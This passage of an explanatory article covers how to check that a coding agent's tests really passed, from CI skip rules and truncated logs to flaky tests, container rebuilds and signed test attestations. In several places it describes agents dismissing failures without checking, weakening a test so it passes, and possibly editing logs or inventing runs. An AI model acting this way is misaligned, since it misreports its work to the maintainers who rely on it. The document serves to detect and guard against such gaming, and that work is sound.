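GitHub makes a similar choice for whole jobs. A project can require certain status checks to pass before anyone merges a pull request. But GitHub's *Status checks* warns that a skipped job "will report its status as 'Success'" and won't block the merge, even if the check is required.

Counting a skipped job as a success is convenient when the job is irrelevant to a change. An example in GitHub's *Using conditions to control job execution* deploys a program only from the company's main repository. If a skipped job counted as a failure, requiring that job would block every merge in a copy of the repository. But a condition can also skip a job that was needed, and that job counts as a success too.

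The outcome depends on why the job didn't run, as GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains:

| Why it didn't run | Result | Can it block a merge? |
|---|---|---|
| A condition on the job was false | "Success" | No |
| The job depends on another job, which failed | Skipped | Possibly not |
| A filter excluded the whole workflow, for example because of which files changed | "Pending" | Yes |

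The middle row describes the most dangerous case. Suppose the shop's refund tests start only after a build job succeeds, and the project requires the refund tests but not the build. If the agent's patch breaks the build, GitHub skips the refund tests, and that skip may make the patch eligible for merging. GitHub's remedy is to add the condition `always()` to the refund test job, which makes it run even if the build failed.

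CI companies disagree on how to report skipped jobs. CircleCI used to report them to code-hosting sites as failures. *Skipped Status Will Now Return Success* (2025) announced a switch to reporting them as successes, to match GitHub, but CircleCI postponed the change after users objected. A reader therefore needs to know which service produced a green tick and how it treats skipped jobs.

A green tick on GitHub may not come from a test run. Anyone with write access to a repository, which can include an agent, can set the state of any status check. A project can guard against this by requiring the check to come from a particular app.

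### What disappears from long logs

Test output can run to thousands of lines, more than an agent can usefully read, so most agent tools shorten it. This can remove a failure from view. Suppose the shop's agent runs two sets of tests in one command and keeps the last five lines:

```
(pytest tests/refunds; pytest tests/shipping) | tail -n 5
```

If two refund tests fail and all the shipping tests pass, the agent may see only the shipping summary, and the exit status is zero. The filter in the Biome case could have hidden errors in the same way.

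Agents do this without being told to. In *Using Claude Code, May 2026*, okuvshynov (2026) reports that Claude Code piped a long-running command through `tail -n 20`, which hid its progress until it finished and lost anything interesting near the beginning of the output unless the agent reran the command.

The software around the agent makes other cuts. *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests agents on web development, removes repeated error messages and irrelevant technical details from failed test runs, then cuts the rest to 3,000 characters. Each failing test usually takes up 5–15 lines, so if the lines average 80 characters, the agent sees two to seven failures. The selection is sensible, and the output still shows the agent that the run failed. But the agent could fix every failure it sees and wrongly conclude that none are left.

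Shortening the output a system stores does more harm than shortening what the agent reads. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on the command output an agent could see, to test whether the limit affected its performance. The experiment was inconclusive because the records kept only about the first 2,000 characters of each output, too little to show whether the smaller limit had ever cut anything. A maintainer with similar records couldn't tell whether a failure had been cut from a test log.

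Even a complete log may not list the tests that ran. *Exploring the Output of Software Testing Tools through a Visual Comparative Analysis* (2026) examined the output of 50 testing tools and found that only 30 showed the result of every test. Some of the others list only failures. Without a total, an empty list of failures could mean that all 31 tests passed or that none ran.

The exit status may be missing too. Some agents type commands into a terminal and read the screen. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) notes that the record of one such agent has no exit status for individual commands and no link between a test and the version of the file it checked. A program has to infer whether the tests passed from the screen text alone. Reading results from text easily goes wrong, as it did when SWE-bench's log-reading scripts treated descriptions as test names.

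Exit status alone isn't enough either. okuvshynov asked Claude Code to write a scoring program for validators, programs that decide whether a file is valid. At first, the scorer treated any nonzero exit status as "invalid", so a validator that crashed on an invalid file got credit for a right answer. When okuvshynov asked for validators to print their verdict instead, Claude Code's revised scorer ignored the exit status, so a validator could print the right answer, crash, and still get credit. A sound scorer should check for both the right printed verdict and a normal exit.

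A short script can give the agent a brief summary without losing anything:

```
pytest > test.log 2>&1
status=$?
tail -n 20 test.log
exit $status
```

It saves all the output, including error messages, then stores pytest's exit status, prints the last 20 lines and returns the stored status. The team still has to keep the file. GitHub archives data on checks after 400 days and permanently deletes it 10 days later.

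### What a log must show before it counts as a pass

Some researchers already reject runs without evidence that tests took place. *EnvPilot* (2026), which has agents prepare projects for testing, counts a run as failed if the agent never started the tests, if the runner found none, or if the log ends without a final tally. For a similar task, *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) requires a results file with at least one test case in it. That would catch an empty run, including one in which the agent's own edit stopped the tests from starting, but it would have accepted six of eight. A log that counts as a pass should show all of the following:

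- the exact command and the version of the code it ran on
- the test runner's own exit status, rather than that of a later command
- a final summary from the runner, so that a crash or timeout can't look like a short, clean run
- the number of tests that ran and the number that should have run, with the second taken from a list the agent can't change
- the name of every test or job that was skipped or allowed to fail, with the reason
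- the complete output, or a clear mark wherever something was cut and a link to the full file

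## Tests that both pass and fail on the same code

Even a complete log usually covers only one run, and a flaky test may give a different result on the next. Such a test can fail on correct code or pass on faulty code if the fault shows up only some of the time.

### Google's measurements

The best-known figures on flaky tests come from Google, where engineers need every test in a project to pass before they submit code or release the project. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of the company's tests had some flakiness. An average project had about 1,000 tests, so about 15 would fail in each full run. If the failures were independent, all 1,000 tests would pass in only about 3 of every 10 million full runs, so Google could hardly have released anything without retries.

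Flaky tests also made new failures at Google hard to interpret. When a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved 84% of the time. Some of these failures may still have been caused by real bugs, since a flaky test can fail for that reason too. Google put a lot of effort into removing flakiness, but new flakiness appeared about as fast as engineers fixed the old.

A year later, Listfield (2017), in *Where do our flaky tests come from?*, counted about 63,000 tests with a flaky run in a single week, or 1.5% of Google's 4.2 million tests. The figure is probably so much lower than 16% because a test that rarely fails will look stable in most weeks. Only 0.5% of small tests were flaky that week, compared with 1.6% of medium tests and 14% of large ones. About a quarter of the tests that used an Android emulator were flaky, but tests that use such tools also tend to be large, and size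 generally predicted flakiness better than the choice of tool. This is a problem for anyone checking an agent's work, because the tests that exercise a whole program give the least repeatable results.

*On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer figure from Google, which reported in 2024 that flaky failures made 3.5% of CI runs fail. This is a share of CI runs rather than of single tests, so it doesn't show whether flakiness has grown since 2016.

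### Why the result changes

Most flaky tests depend on something that the test's author didn't control:

- Timing: Rafi, Sumon and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures*, describe a test in Apache Commons Collections, a Java library, that writes the same data in two ways and compares the outputs. Each output includes the time to the nearest second, so the test fails if the clock reaches the next second between the two writes.
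- Test order: in the comments on Micco's post, published by Google (2016), a reader describes tests that are stable alone but fail alongside certain others because they share temporary files. The reader's system runs recently failed tests first, which keeps putting the same tests together.
- Shared state: a MySQL test counts how often the program creates and destroys certain objects, but never resets its counters. It passes the first time and fails if it runs again in the same process.
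- Randomness: a model-written test for the database DuckDB draws 10,000 random numbers and expects a measure of their spread to be 250, although the result depends on the numbers drawn.
- Network: Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, found a test of a cryptocurrency trading site that waits up to 90 seconds for live prices. On a single commit, it failed 44 times and passed three times.
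- Files: a test that writes to disk can fail when the disk is full.

In the July 2026 comparison, Jhanglani and colleagues found random values and system clock calls more often in agents' tests than in human ones (5.2% against 3.1%). Agents' tests also accessed files more often (4.4% against 3.5%), while human tests used fixed waiting times slightly more often. These are code patterns that can cause flakiness, not results of repeated runs.

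### Tests that language models wrote for four databases

Berndt, Bach and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Mistral Large to extend more than 5,000 test files from SAP HANA, a commercial database, and three open-source databases. Each prompt contained an existing test file and asked for more tests of unusual cases. The researchers ran every existing and generated test 30 times and counted a test as flaky if it both passed and failed. They ran each C++ test or SQL test file in its own container so that interference between tests would have little effect on the results.

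| Database | Flaky existing tests | Flaky generated tests, both models |
|---|---|---|
| SAP HANA | 13 of 19,947 (0.07%) | 11 of 3,451 (0.32%) |
| MySQL | 13 of 2,127 (0.61%) | 5 of 1,110 (0.45%) |
| SQLite | 0 of 388,282 | 10 of 179,050 (0.006%) |
| DuckDB | 0 of 236,185 | 89 of 158,385 (0.06%) |

The totals for generated tests leave out those that didn't compile or never passed. In three of the four databases, the generated tests were flaky more often than the existing ones, though the rates were low and the counts for SAP HANA and MySQL are small. The comparison may also be unfair to the models, because developers have had years to repair or delete flaky existing tests and nobody had reviewed the generated ones.

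Of the 115 flaky generated tests, 72 relied on a row order that the database doesn't guarantee, all of them for DuckDB. A query can return its rows in any order unless it includes `ORDER BY`. In one case, GPT-4o combined two rows and expected them back in the order it had written them. Another 12 tests left something behind that made a repeated run fail, nine had problems with simultaneous operations, five with files, four with randomness and two with time. The containers prevented most problems caused by the order in which tests run, so the study can't show how common those would be in an ordinary project.

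Some of the flakiness came from the examples in the prompt. Nine of the 12 tests that failed when repeated were for one SAP HANA file, where the models had reused a helper function that increases a counter without resetting it. That function also made existing tests flaky.

Berndt and colleagues measured this copying by adding an assertion that randomly failed half the time to the existing C++ tests. GPT-4o copied it into 69% of its new SAP HANA tests and 42% of its new MySQL tests. Mistral copied it into 78% and 58%, respectively. The researchers suspect that the models relied more on the prompt for SAP HANA because its source code wasn't in their training data. They advise developers to fix flaky tests before asking a model to write more.

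Both models are old, and they wrote the tests without running them. A coding agent would normally run a new test, but a test that fails at random half the time still has a 50% chance of passing on the first run.

### What a pass means after a retry

Suppose an agent's patch for the online shop introduces a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. When two customers order the last item at the same moment, the shop sometimes sells it to both. A test of this situation fails in 30% of runs.

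At Google, developers could mark a test as flaky so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. If each run fails independently with probability *f*, the chance of at least one pass in *n* tries is:

P(at least one pass) = 1 − *f*^*n*

With *f* = 0.3 and three tries, the probability that the shop's faulty patch gets through is 1 − 0.027, or 97.3%. If the agent retries without limit until the test passes, the patch gets through every time.

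The test may also fail occasionally on a correct patch, for instance because the machine is slow. If that happens in 5% of runs, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Correct patch accepted | Faulty patch accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 95% | 70% | 1.4 |
| Up to three tries, one pass is enough | 99.99% | 97.3% | 1.03 |
| Three runs, all must pass | 86% | 34% | 2.5 |
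| Ten runs, all must pass | 60% | 3% | 21 |

Retrying failed tests nearly eliminates false alarms, but a pass then hardly distinguishes a correct patch from a faulty one. Requiring ten passes gives much stronger evidence that a patch is correct, but it also rejects four in ten correct patches.

Reporting only the last run has the same effect as retrying, and it also discards the most useful evidence. Suppose the test fails twice and then passes. The probability of that sequence is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 6.3% with the faulty patch and 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.24% with a correct one, which makes it about 27 times as likely with the faulty patch. If 60% of such patches are correct and the rest have this fault, someone who sees all three results should estimate a 5% chance that this patch is correct. Someone who knows only that the test passed within three tries would estimate about 61%.

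### How many runs are enough

Repeated runs can also be used to look for an intermittent fault. The chance of seeing it at least once is:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

A fault that appears in 10% of runs has a 94.8% chance of showing up at least once in 28 runs and a 95.3% chance in 29, so 95% confidence requires 29 runs. In the database study, 30 runs gave a 99% chance of catching a test that fails 15% of the time but only a 26% chance of catching one that fails 1% of the time, so the true number of flaky tests was probably higher than 115.

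By the same formula, if a test never fails in *n* runs, its failure rate is unlikely to be above roughly 3/*n*, because a test with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing every time. Thirty passes in a row are therefore consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%, and 500 passes with a rate of about 0.6%. Gültekin and colleagues describe an earlier dataset whose creators ran each project's tests 10,000 times and still didn't find all the flaky ones.

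These calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same, but it can change with the machine. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 known flaky tests on different hardware, and only 62 both passed and failed again. Another 61 passed every time in up to 100 runs. A hundred passes on a developer's laptop are good evidence of how a test behaves on that laptop, but the test may still fail on a busy CI server.

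### Reruns, quarantine and fixed seeds

Reruns are the most common remedy, but they can take many hours of computing. Gültekin and colleagues report that SAP uses 500 hours of computing time a day to rerun flaky failures for a single stage of SAP HANA's testing. Reruns also delay the discovery of real faults. In Micco's example, a developer's change breaks a test that takes 15 minutes to run. Because Google's rule requires three failures, the developer learns of the break only after 45 minutes, and must then work out whether the change broke the test or the test failed three times by chance.

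Quarantining a flaky test stops it from blocking a release. Google had a tool that automatically quarantined tests that became too flaky and filed bug reports so that someone would repair them. Micco warns that this "could easily mask a real race condition". In the shop, quarantining the last-item test would allow the release of the fault it had detected. One reader of the post described a safer version, in which unreliable tests no longer block changes but still run hundreds of times per build to look for faults.

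A seed is the starting number from which a program generates its random values, so the same seed always produces the same values. Fixing the seed would make the DuckDB test repeatable, but the test would then check only one set of 10,000 numbers and could miss a bug that other numbers would trigger. Alternatively, the test can use a new seed for each run and record it, so that a developer can repeat any failure. Neither approach helps when a test's results vary because of timing or a slow website.

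Recording every attempt takes little effort and works whatever the cause of the flakiness. It lets a reader make the calculation for two failures and a pass. It also lets a team notice when a test's failure rate changes, which isn't possible if the system stores only the final green result. Google built a tool that looks for such changes and tries to find the code change responsible. If the shop's last-item test used to fail in 5% of runs and fails in 30% after the agent's patch, the increase is evidence against the patch, even though the test was already flaky.

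### Real failures dismissed as flaky

People may stop taking a test's failures seriously once they know it is flaky. Micco writes that ignoring legitimate failures in flaky tests was "quite common" at Google, and that developers sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and later found that their code had caused it. Micco compares this to pilots ignoring an alarm that had often been false. A reader asked how often flaky tests were hiding real bugs and was told that Google kept no accurate count.

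Flakiness may also come from a bug in the program rather than the test. In that case, as Listfield points out, ignoring the test means ignoring a fault that users can encounter. A customer buying the shop's last item could hit the fault even if the test passes within three tries.

Agents dismiss failures too. Those in *FeatureArc* usually did so without checking, which has the same effect whether or not they called the test flaky. Some of these dismissals may have been right, since Wang and colleagues found that 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test still passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. The rest didn't, which is reason enough to investigate. Stages that ended with a pass did only slightly better, so the agents' own test results were a poor guide to whether the code would pass the hidden tests.

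An agent can check whether its patch caused a test failure by running the test on the starting code. If the test fails there with the same error, that is good evidence that the problem is older than the patch. A single pass is much weaker evidence that the patch caused the failure, because a flaky test that fails 10% of the time will still pass nine times out of ten. The agent would need 29 passes in a row on the starting code to rule out a 10% failure rate with 95% confidence.

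### How well models recognise flaky tests

A model that could recognise a flaky test by reading it would save many reruns. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026) gave this task to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Coder. The best result was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a dataset where about 3% of the tests were flaky, at most about one in ten of the tests that a model flagged were actually flaky. When the researchers repeated the same question, up to a quarter of the answers changed.

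People also find it hard to recognise flaky tests. Two reviewers looked at 50 known flaky tests and rated how likely a skilled Java developer would be to recognise each one. About a quarter of their ratings were "very unlikely". In one example, the test calls a function that changes a counter as a side effect, and nothing in the test shows this.

Gültekin and colleagues found that flawed evaluations accounted for the much better results reported for earlier detectors. In a widely used dataset, the examples of stable tests were repaired versions of flaky ones, so a detector could learn to recognise the repairs. Tests from the same project also appeared in both the training data and the evaluation. After the researchers corrected both problems, their versions of two published detectors found only 2% and 12% of the flaky tests.

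They argue that flakiness depends on how the test, the program and the environment interact, so it isn't a fixed property of the test's code. Even with the CI log, they could identify the cause for only 36 of 86 flaky tests of whole web applications. They therefore suggest judging each failure from the evidence of its run, instead of labelling tests as flaky in advance. Neither study let a model rerun tests or change the conditions, as a current coding agent can, so the poor results may not apply to agents that do this.

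### Repairing them

Models have done better at repairs when they start from a reproducible failure. Uber built a system that uses a language model to explore how a program's functions call one another and then proposes a fix. *FlakyGuard* (2025) reports that, over six months, the system produced fixes for 47.6% of reproducible flaky tests and developers accepted 51.8% of those fixes. About a quarter of the reproducible flaky tests therefore received an accepted fix. These figures exclude tests whose failures Uber couldn't reproduce, which are probably harder to repair. At Google, Ziftci and Cavalcanti developed a technique for an earlier step, locating the code that causes the flakiness.

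A repaired test that passes a few times may still be flaky. In the Commons Collections example, if the two writes are five milliseconds apart, the clock reaches a new second between them in only about 0.5% of runs, so a 95% chance of seeing a failure takes about 600 runs. Rafi and colleagues instead put a two-second pause between the writes, which made the original test fail every time. The repaired test passed once with the same pause, which is better evidence that the repair works than hundreds of passes without it.

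Someone should also check what a repair removed. The Commons Collections developers made their test stable by comparing only the first line and the number of lines. That was reasonable because the time on the other line was never supposed to match. But an agent could also stabilise the shop's last-item test by no longer checking how many customers received the item.

### Flaky tests in agent benchmarks

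Benchmarks for coding agents have the same problem, though direct measurements are scarce. When Xu and Wu replayed agents' checks, 15 of the 2,933 that had passed for the agent (0.5%) failed on the same code. The true share of flaky checks is probably higher, because a single replay has a one-in-ten chance of exposing a check that fails 10% of the time. Wang, Pradel and Liu repeated suspicious tests 20 times when they re-examined SWE-bench, but 20 passes can't rule out failure rates below about 14%.

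Some benchmarks also depend on things that change over time. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) cites a review that found website changes had broken some of the checks in OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, so an agent could do the same work as before and get a different score.

A little flakiness can matter when a benchmark requires every test to pass, as SWE-bench does. If a task has 100 tests and each fails by chance in 0.1% of runs, about one correct patch in ten will fail. Retrying the failed tests would let most of those patches pass, but it would also accept more patches with intermittent faults.

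## Repeating the checks from a clean copy: SWE-bench's move to containers

Rerunning a test on one machine can't show whether it will pass on another. In 2024, SWE-bench's developers changed how the benchmark runs tests because the results depended partly on the computer used.

### From conda to containers

At first, people who scored agents on SWE-bench built the test environments on their own computers with conda, which installs Python and a project's packages in a separate folder. The developers had expected this to make results reproducible, but SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) describes the setup as "underspecified" in hindsight. If a benchmark doesn't fix the version of every package, two people who install the same environment a few months apart can end up with different software.

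The developers first tried to repair the conda setup. According to SWE-bench's *Changelog* (2024), the April 15 release specified package versions explicitly and let each project set environment variables (named settings that programs read from the system) for its tests. Results still varied with the platform and users' configurations.

In June, with help from OpenAI, the developers switched to containers. A container runs programs with their own files, libraries and settings, largely separate from the rest of the computer. Each container starts from a stored image. Docker, the most common container tool, builds images by following instructions in a file called a Dockerfile. SWE-bench builds each image in three layers. A base layer holds basic system tools, one of about 60 environment layers holds packages that many tasks share, and a final layer specific to the task adds the project's code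 and any remaining packages.

To check the new setup, the developers scored the human-written reference fixes, which passed consistently on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks. On the other five, a failure isn't evidence that an agent's code is wrong, because even the reference fix doesn't reliably pass. The announcement gives no such figure for conda, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### What the containers left open

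According to SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide*, containers eliminate differences between environments. That is mostly true for people who use the same image, but less so for people who each build an image from the same Dockerfile.

Epoch AI found that SWE-bench's Dockerfiles generally don't specify exact package versions. For example, the setup script for one Django task requires `asgiref >= 3.3.2`, so a later build may install a later version. A build also fails if a package is no longer available online, and some of the tasks date from 2015. Epoch AI could build 2,290 of the 2,294 images. After the switch to containers, a user opened a bug report titled "Jinja2 is not pinned for sphinx", which is listed on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

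To fix this, Epoch AI built the images once and published them, so that everyone can download the same files. It also reduced their total size from 684 to 67 GiB by sharing more layers between tasks. On release, the images had only the tag "latest", a label that a publisher can later move to a different image. Epoch AI also published images of 1,819 tasks for ARM processors but hadn't tested them.

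Even identical container images can give different results on machines of different speeds. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has recalibrated time, processor and memory limits, and has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Its developers also repaired and removed tasks, so the new limits may not explain the whole improvement.

Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited an earlier version, Terminal-Bench 2.0, in *Benchmarks as Software* and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. The causes they name include changes in external software after the benchmark's release and faulty instructions or tests. After the defects were repaired, agents' scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed.

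### Why a pass may not leave the agent's workspace

An agent's workspace accumulates changes as it works, and not all of them end up in the commit. In the online shop, a test could pass for the agent and fail for the maintainer for any of these reasons:

- Uncommitted files: the agent puts the shipping rules in a new file but forgets to add it to the commit.
- Cached builds: the tests use a compiled file left over from an earlier version of the code.
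- Installed packages: the agent installs a missing package by hand and doesn't add it to the project's list.
- Environment variables: the agent's terminal has a setting that switches on free shipping, and no other machine has it.
- Network services: a test fetches tax rates from a website that later changes or goes offline.
- The clock: a test of a Christmas discount passes only until the discount expires.
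- The processor: a package has no version for the maintainer's type of processor, or fewer cores change the order in which two operations finish.

*HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much leftovers of this kind can matter. The paper's agent prepares projects for testing and writes a setup script that others can run. In one experiment on 54 projects, the researchers let the agent repair problems in a running container but did not save the repairs to the script. The setup passed the agent's own checks for 36 projects. When the researchers ran the scripts in clean containers, 20 projects passed those checks, and only 14 of those also passed the benchmark's checks.

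The normal version of the agent saves every repair and reruns the whole script in a clean container before accepting it. Its figures were 52, 52 and 49. The researchers deliberately disabled saving for the first set of figures, so those figures don't estimate how ordinary agents perform. They do show that a working container can be poor evidence that anyone else can recreate it.

### Hermetic environments

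A hermetic environment has only fixed, declared inputs, so nothing outside it can change a test's result. Few environments meet this standard completely, but several common tools come close in different ways.

| Tool | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file | The exact version of every package, including those that other packages need | The operating system, the compilers and anything that an installation script downloads |
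| Container image | All the files in the environment and its default settings | The clock, the processor, the core of the host's operating system and, by default, the network |
| Nix | Every declared input to a build, including compilers and system libraries | The processor, the number of cores and sometimes the date |
| Bazel | The declared inputs of each build step and test | System software that the project hasn't declared and, by default, the network |

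When a package manager first works out which versions fit together, it records them in the lock file, and later installations use those versions. Most lock files also store a digest of each package, so the installation stops if the package's contents have changed. Many teams use both approaches, installing from a lock file when they build a container image.

Nix is a package manager that treats each package as the result of a calculation on its inputs, such as source code, compilers and build instructions. It includes a digest of those inputs in the name of the folder where it stores the result. If any input changes, Nix builds a separate version in another folder. It runs each build in a sandbox that hides any software installed on the machine but not declared as an input.

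Bazel, a build tool from Google, applies a similar idea to single build steps and tests. It reruns a test only if a declared input has changed, and otherwise reports the stored result with the label "cached". This saves a lot of time, but if the shop's tax test depends on a website, Bazel can keep reporting an old pass after the website has changed. The option `--nocache_test_results` forces a new run.

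### Rebuilding 709,816 packages

A strict way to test whether a tool has fixed every input is to build the same software twice and compare the results bit by bit. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) did this in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* with 17 snapshots of Nix's main package collection from 2017 to 2023. They ran 709,816 builds and compared the results with the files the project's own servers had produced years earlier.

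In every snapshot, more than 99% of the packages still built. This agrees with *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (2024), in which the same researchers rebuilt 99.94% of about 14,000 packages from a six-year-old snapshot. Bit-identical results were less common. Apart from a sharp dip in June 2020, their share ranged from 69% to 91% and trended upward.

An update to pip, Python's package installer, changed how it compiled Python files. That change alone reduced the share of Python packages with identical results to 6%. By April 2023 the share had risen to 98%.

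Malka and colleagues searched the differing files for four common causes. Build dates appeared in 14.8% of the packages they examined. Environment variables, which in Nix include the number of processor cores, and random build labels each appeared in 2.2%. Details of the machine's operating system appeared in 1.3%. Together these causes accounted for the differences in only about a fifth of the packages, so the cause remains unknown for most of them.

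A package that contains a different build date will usually behave the same, so the share of identical builds probably understates how often tests would give the same result. *Nix: A Solution With Problems*, cited here as *Nix* (2026), suggests calling Nix builds "repeatable" because they produce working software even when the bits differ. The rebuilding rates also depend on the project's archive, from which the researchers took each package's source code and build tools. A reviewer who wants to repeat a test years later should therefore keep the finished image as well as the recipe for building it.

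### A command for the reviewer

Suppose the shop's agent has committed its new shipping test first and the fix in the next commit. The maintainer can check both versions with this script, after replacing the text in angle brackets:

```bash
image='registry.example/shop-tests@sha256:<64-character digest>'
fixed='<40-character hash of the commit with the fix>'
before='<40-character hash of the commit before it>'

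check() {  # commit, expected exit status, expected summary
  git archive "$1" | docker run --rm -i --network none "$image" \
    sh -c 'mkdir /tmp/shop && cd /tmp/shop && tar -xf - &&
           python -m pytest -q tests' > "$1.log" 2>&1
  status=$?
  [ "$status" -eq "$2" ] && grep -q "^$3 in " "$1.log"
}

check "$fixed"  0 "31 passed"           || exit 1
check "$before" 1 "1 failed, 30 passed" || exit 1
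echo "Both versions gave the expected results"
```

The commit hash identifies one exact version of the code, and `git archive` exports only the files in that commit, leaving out uncommitted files and old builds. For most projects, the export takes a second or less.

The image should contain Python, pytest and the shop's packages, but not the shop's own code, because the tests might load that copy by mistake. Unlike a tag, the digest can't later point to something else, though it can stand for a set of images, one for each type of processor. Downloading a large image can take minutes the first time, but later runs start almost at once. On a 16-core machine, scoring the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite took about 30 minutes when Docker had to build each task's final layer, and under 15 minutes when it had already stored them all.

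The `--network none` option cuts the container off from other machines, although a test can still start a server inside the container and connect to it. The option adds no time to the run, but the image must already contain every necessary package.

The word `tests` selects the whole test folder, and running it takes most of the time. If the tests take ten minutes, the two runs take about 20 minutes. To save time, the maintainer could run only the shipping tests on the old version and adjust the expected count.

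The last line of `check` requires both the right exit status and the right summary. If the fixed version skips a test, the summary no longer matches "31 passed", even though pytest still returns zero. Warnings change the summary as well, so a project whose tests produce them needs a looser pattern.

The run on the old version should fail at the shipping test's assertion, and the maintainer can confirm this in the log. The script already rules out a test file that can't load, because pytest normally exits with code 2 in that case instead of 1. If the agent put the test and the fix in the same commit, the maintainer has to copy the test onto the old code first, as Xu and Wu did in their replays.

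The script doesn't keep the clock or the processor the same from one run to the next. Docker can limit a container's memory and processor use, which helps with tests that depend on speed, but a test of the Christmas discount has to set its own date.

### Agents that prepare the environment

The script needs a suitable container image, and many projects don't have one. Building one can be hard because an early mistake may not show until much later. When one agent prepared DataHub, a data catalogue, it installed version 17 of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs. The installation gave no error, but that version no longer supports an old hashing method that the project's web interface needs. The failure appeared seven commands later.

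Li and colleagues tested their agent on four collections of projects, with three attempts at each project. The table shows its results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Collection | What counts as success | At least one of three attempts | All three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent-Bench, 50 projects | The build works and the test results match the expected counts | 80.0% | 46.0% |
| Repo2Run-Bench, 420 projects | The test runner can at least find the tests | 94.0% | 61.2% |
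| SetupBench, 54 projects | A command chosen for the project succeeds | 90.7% | 46.3% |
| Installamatic-Bench, 40 projects | At least one test passes | 92.5% | 55.0% |

The figures for at least one success are high, but a maintainer who lets the agent try only once can't count on them. The strictest standard also gave the lowest figure for at least one success. Pytest may find the tests in an environment that lacks what they need to run. The average attempt took 14–21 minutes and cost 18–45 cents, which is little for an image a project can reuse many times.

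*EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) compared a specialised agent with general ones on building a working Docker environment for each of 54 projects. With four older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, the specialised agent produced 43.5 working environments on average, while Codex and Claude Code produced 23.5. But the general agents averaged under a minute and a half per project, whereas EnvAgent spent 12–43 minutes building, reading the errors and revising, so the comparison reflects persistence as much as specialised design.

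In *SetupX*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) had several agents, all using the same Qwen model, set up 100 Python projects. SetupX succeeded on 92%, 19 percentage points more than Claude Code. One AI agent inspected each finished environment for faults, and a second checked every reported fault and dismissed those that the evidence didn't support. This is better than letting an agent grade itself, but the same model did the setup and the judging, and SetupX's developers designed the judging procedure.

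Agents also have trouble describing the environments their own new programs need. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025), Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues ran 300 agent-written projects on clean machines, using only the packages the agents had listed. Overall, 68.3% of the projects worked as delivered, with rates ranging from 89.2% in Python to 44.0% in Java. Most failures came from errors in the code, such as wrong file paths, rather than missing packages, so a clean run can expose ordinary bugs too.

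In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) applied the same idea to 50 tasks in four languages and let the agents see the errors from the clean containers. Claude Code's programs worked at the first attempt in 96% of JavaScript tasks but only 18% of Java tasks. After up to ten rounds of repair, every combination of agent and language reached 94–100%. Most repairs took at most three rounds, so running the clean check while the agent is still working seems worthwhile.

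### Results that are repeatably wrong

A clean environment makes a test's result more consistent, even when the test is wrong. If the expected 5-euro fee in a test came from the shop's faulty code, that code will pass the test on every machine.

A mistake in the image is also repeated in every run. Cheng and colleagues warn that an image can build and start normally while some tests are silently skipped because an optional package is missing. Everyone who downloads that image will skip the same tests, so matching results from ten reviewers are no better evidence about those tests than a result from one. Comparing the number of tests run with the expected number can reveal the gap, but only if the expected number doesn't come from a run in the same image.

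Some behaviour can't be tested in a sealed container. Of the 300 projects that Vangala and colleagues ran, 14 started but needed outside services, such as databases, to work fully. Cheng and colleagues had to provide Nvidia A100 graphics processors for some of their projects, which a container image can't supply.

The shop's checkout has this problem with its payment provider. With the network off, a test can use a mock or a stored response, but it will keep passing after the provider changes its service. The shop therefore also needs a test against the provider's live test system. That test's result may be different next month, so its record should include the date and the version of the service, if the provider publishes one.

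## Signed test results from a trusted runner: the in-toto test-result format

A maintainer who reruns the tests from a clean copy doesn't have to trust anyone else's log. Many people lack the code, hardware or time to do this, so they rely on a record of someone else's run. A log that an agent pastes into a pull request is only text, so the agent could change "2 failed, 29 passed" to "31 passed", or write the whole log without running anything. To use the log as evidence, a reader needs to know who ran the tests and on which version of the code.

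An attestation can answer both questions. It is a signed statement that a named party ran a named process on an exactly identified piece of software and got a stated result. The open-source project in-toto defines a common format for attestations about how software is made, and a specific form of it for test results.

### What an independent run adds

CI already runs the tests on a machine other than the agent's. How much this adds depends on what the agent can still change:

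| If the agent controls | It could |
|---|---|
| The runner, which is the machine that executes the tests | Alter files or output during the run |
| The workflow, which is the file that tells CI what to run | Replace the test command with one that prints "31 passed" |
| The signing key | Sign the result of a run that never happened |

If the agent controls none of these, a pass is good evidence that the tests ran and passed. In the earlier example of 1,000 patches, 690 passed the tests and 83% of those were correct. If the agent also falsely reports a pass for one in ten of the 310 that failed, the maintainer sees 721 reported passes, and only 79% of those patches are correct. An independent run removes the 31 false reports and brings the share back to 83%. To raise it further, the team needs better tests. The gain from an independent run may be smaller in practice, since agents seem to invent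 test runs only rarely.

### The test-result format field by field

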